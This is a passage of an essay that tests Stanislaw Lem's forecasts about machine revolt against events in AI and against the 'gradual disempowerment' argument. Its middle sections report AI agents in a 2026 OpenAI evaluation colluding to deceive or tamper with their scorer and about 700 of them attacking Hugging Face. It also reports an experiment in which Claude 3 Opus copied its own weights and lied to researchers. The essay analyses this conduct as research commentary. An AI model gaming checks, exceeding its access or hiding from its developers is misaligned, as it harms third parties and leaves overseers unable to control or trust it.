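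Lem expected that a machine might develop a personality its makers had not intended, and Sydney did. He also expected such a personality to be unlike a human one, but Sydney's moodiness and wounded pride are familiar human traits. He did not foresee that machines would learn mostly from human writing, which includes many stories that repeat the myth of machine revolt he wanted to get rid of.

Brown reads the same pages of *Summa* more favourably, as a forecast that machine intelligence would be alien to ours. He points to the "jaggedness" of language models, meaning that their strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. That mismatch is better evidence for Lem than anything about how the models talk.

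### Machines for most paid work

Lem's denial that anyone intends to replace humanity is harder to assess, because he recognised only two cases, the single workplace and civilisation as a whole. The stated aims of AI companies fall between the two. OpenAI was founded to develop artificial general intelligence, which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

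Neither aim amounts to replacing humanity with machines, so Lem's denial holds on a strict reading. The definition describes what the systems could do and leaves open whether employers would dismiss anyone. People also do many things besides paid work, such as raising children and voting, and OpenAI says it wants the technology to benefit everyone.

On a looser reading, Lem's argument looks dated. He could disregard the workplace because he was thinking of one steel mill or one office at a time. A system that outperformed people at most paid work would affect nearly every workplace at once, and most adults depend on work for their income. Some of the world's most valuable companies now seriously intend to build such a system, though in 1964 it was reasonable to say that nobody did.

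The automated researcher is closer to the intelligence amplifier, which Lem wanted. But he discussed the amplifier as a tool for people facing problems too hard for them. He paid little attention to what would happen if it were used mainly to design the next amplifier.

### What happened in July 2026

The best-documented test of the "no revolt" forecast began as a routine evaluation. OpenAI was testing its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether AI can exploit known software weaknesses. It had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to see what the models could do, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says it never intended to publicly release the research model, which drove most of what followed.

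The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In outline, it describes these events:

1. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of their tasks were impossible by accident, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.
2. From 8 July, agents found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 took part, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week.
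3. They soon worked out how to produce the code that each task required as proof of success. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it and to fail them for cheating, so they organised joint projects to deceive the scorer or tamper with it.
4. On 11 July one of these projects grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined in.

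Early reports said the agents had broken into another company to steal the answers. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's investigators also believe that OpenAI had never put in place the check the agents expected, so the agents could have passed with the codes they already had.

Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and it found no evidence of changes to its public models.

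These findings are somewhat uncertain. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. Words such as "want" and "expect" are shorthand for what the agents under study wrote in their reasoning, and nobody knows how well that matches what happened inside the models.

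### A target or a rebellion?

Commentators on the incident were not discussing Lem, but their disagreement bears on his forecast. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had done what it was asked, but had cheated to do it. "It's not gone rogue," he said. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* cites experts who likewise say the models were pursuing a goal people had given them, in ways nobody had anticipated.

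Woodward spoke before METR published its findings, but others still held this view afterwards. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* rejects the headlines about "rogue AI" and notes that about 95 percent of the agents involved came from a single internal model. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as three successive "AI civilisations". Her complaint about anthropomorphic language is much the same as Lem's about demons.

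On this view, Lem was right. OpenAI used a passing grade as a proxy for hacking skill, and the agents did harm because they pursued that grade too hard. Lem's steel mill, which bankrupts its competitors, goes wrong in the same way.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, also sees no sign that the model had developed malicious goals. He still thinks "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, and he told Scientific American that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Scott Alexander lists several mitigating factors in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, including that the safeguards were switched off and that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking. He nevertheless compares the attack to the work of a nation state, and adds that OpenAI seems not to have learned that its own agents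 were involved until days after Hugging Face reported the break-in.

Fortune (2026) describes how the same kind of persistence could lead to a larger loss of control. In an earlier experiment, researchers strongly instructed Claude 3 Opus to pursue a goal. It copied what it took to be its own weights to another server, then lied about this to researchers posing as its developers. OpenAI could still identify the model behind the Hugging Face attack and restrict its access, but the problem would be much harder if a model had copied itself somewhere nobody could find it or switch it off.

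This suggests that Lem refuted the wrong fear. He showed that a machine need not hate anybody, and treated this as a reason to stop worrying about revolt. But a machine pursuing a goal can come into conflict with its makers without malice, because they are in its way.

Lem already had most of this argument. His ruling machine looks for a new route whenever its advisers block the old one, but it never tries to disable that brake, although doing so would be the shortest route. OpenAI's agents spent much of their effort on the equivalent of the brake, the scorer that would judge them. Even in *Golem XIV*, which Orliński reads as a serious warning, the supercomputer refuses orders but has no interest in power.

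METR's findings also fit poorly with the idea that the agents were only carrying out their task. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task and joined in anyway. Some risked their own success in experiments to gather information for the group, and an agent that gives up its own grade to help others is no longer doing what its operator asked. In some cases the agent gave up less than it appears, because it thought it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the code too early.

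A revolt in the sense of the sixth claim requires machines to work against their operators for ends that no operator has set. The agents certainly worked against OpenAI's wishes, but mostly for the end OpenAI had given them, along with some loyalty to the group that nobody had asked for. On this evidence, Lem's forecast has narrowly survived. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. If agents had found a way to carry on after their test was over, that would have been much stronger evidence against him.

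### Losing influence without a revolt

Lem assumed that people could lose control of a society only by handing it to a ruling machine or, in the myth he rejected, by being overthrown. Kulveit and colleagues describe another possibility, in which people delegate one useful task after another until they have little influence left. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, though far from perfectly.
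2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A second safeguard works without anyone's intention, because none of these systems can run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the systems no longer need people, and both safeguards weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
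5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from automation, for example, use the money to influence politics and public opinion.
6. In the end people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and they might not even be able to secure the necessities of life.

Companies and states depend on human labour, a safeguard that is easy to overlook because it has always been there. For more than a century, about 60 percent of US income has gone to workers. People spend their wages, so companies make what people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has to keep some of the population content. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd.

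A government could have less incentive to look after its citizens if less of its tax came from their work. Suppose it gets 90 of every 100 in tax from people's work and 10 from the profits of AI. If it neglects its schools so badly that people's earnings fall by a tenth, it loses 9. If the proportions are reversed, the same neglect loses it 1. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports only a tendency, because Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, however, and the fear here is about democracies that later stop depending on their citizens.

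Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI profits and share them out would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Their income would last only as long as the state chose to pay it.

They distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment" people may be richer than ever but have little say in where the economy is going. In "absolute disempowerment" they also lose the means to look after themselves, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Neither outcome requires an AI system to seek power or disobey an instruction.

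### What Lem's pages lack

Kulveit and colleagues share Lem's view that machines can take control away from people while doing what people asked of them. They also share his doubts about overseers: they expect oversight boards to struggle with the web of systems that carries out policy, and think any review may depend on still more AI, a worry Lem raised in "Doubts and Antinomies". Lem's point that a regulator's goals may coincide with society's at first and diverge later would fit their argument with little change.

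The largest difference is in how the machines gain power. In Lem's thought experiment, a country chooses to install a ruling machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes machines gaining power without anyone making that choice. A company that keeps strict human oversight falls behind one that does not, and a state that relies on people for its defence and administration fears falling behind other states. Lem did imagine rival steel mills, but he used the rivalry to explain the damage the mills would do, and hardly at all to explain why their owners would give up control. Foreign countries appear in his account mainly as places where a mill's competitors might suffer.

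Lem's advice to keep the decision in human hands is therefore a weaker protection than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still make every decision but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. Lem came close to this when he imagined people who obey machine advisers because the advice has been good, but he did not add that competition from rivals might force them to obey.

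Lem also missed the value of human labour as a safeguard. He saw a dismissed steelworker as the victim of a moral decision, but did not consider how the worker's ability to strike had protected everyone else. He compared a society that needs force to stay stable to a collapsing building held together by iron clamps. But such a government has always needed people to apply that force. If AI ran its surveillance and weapons, it might last a long time.

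### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that events would run so smoothly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he accuses *Gradual Disempowerment* of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society simply adapts. He points out that the feedback loops in the paper all make things worse. Real societies also produce feedback that slows a technology down, because people notice what is happening to them, form opinions about it and organise.

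His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the rioters who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have used strikes and collective bargaining to win rules on AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

Jedlička also objects to the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and with different results. European labour law and social security might soften the loss of jobs, for instance, while the Chinese state can control both the technology and what people hear about it.

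Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this. They ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that AI companies would have the money to shape politics and culture in their favour, while an AI-equipped police force could detect and suppress unrest early. If some countries held back, the countries whose people had the least influence might end up with the strongest economies. They think it is still possible to prevent this outcome.

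The historical cases support neither side clearly. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. But the industrial economy still needed workers after the Luddites' defeat, and later generations used that need to win better conditions. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Their forecast depends on AI eventually outperforming people at nearly all mental work, including whatever new jobs appear. If many such jobs still need people, human labour will remain a safeguard, though a weaker one.

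Both papers make arguments about the future, with little measurement so far. Kulveit and colleagues suggest quantities researchers could track, such as the complexity of new laws and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A steady rise in that share would be a reason to take their warning more seriously, though it would not show that people had lost the power to reverse the trend.

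Lem allows for more resistance than *Gradual Disempowerment* does. His citizens would fetch water from rivers and wells to avoid the machine's chemical, and he expects the steel mill's owners to protest if its "brain" decided to halve their profits. Jedlička thinks such resistance could become an organised conflict between people who live off the AI industry and people who have lost their livelihoods to it. He adds that it could begin well before the machines can do what people fear, because people act on what they expect.
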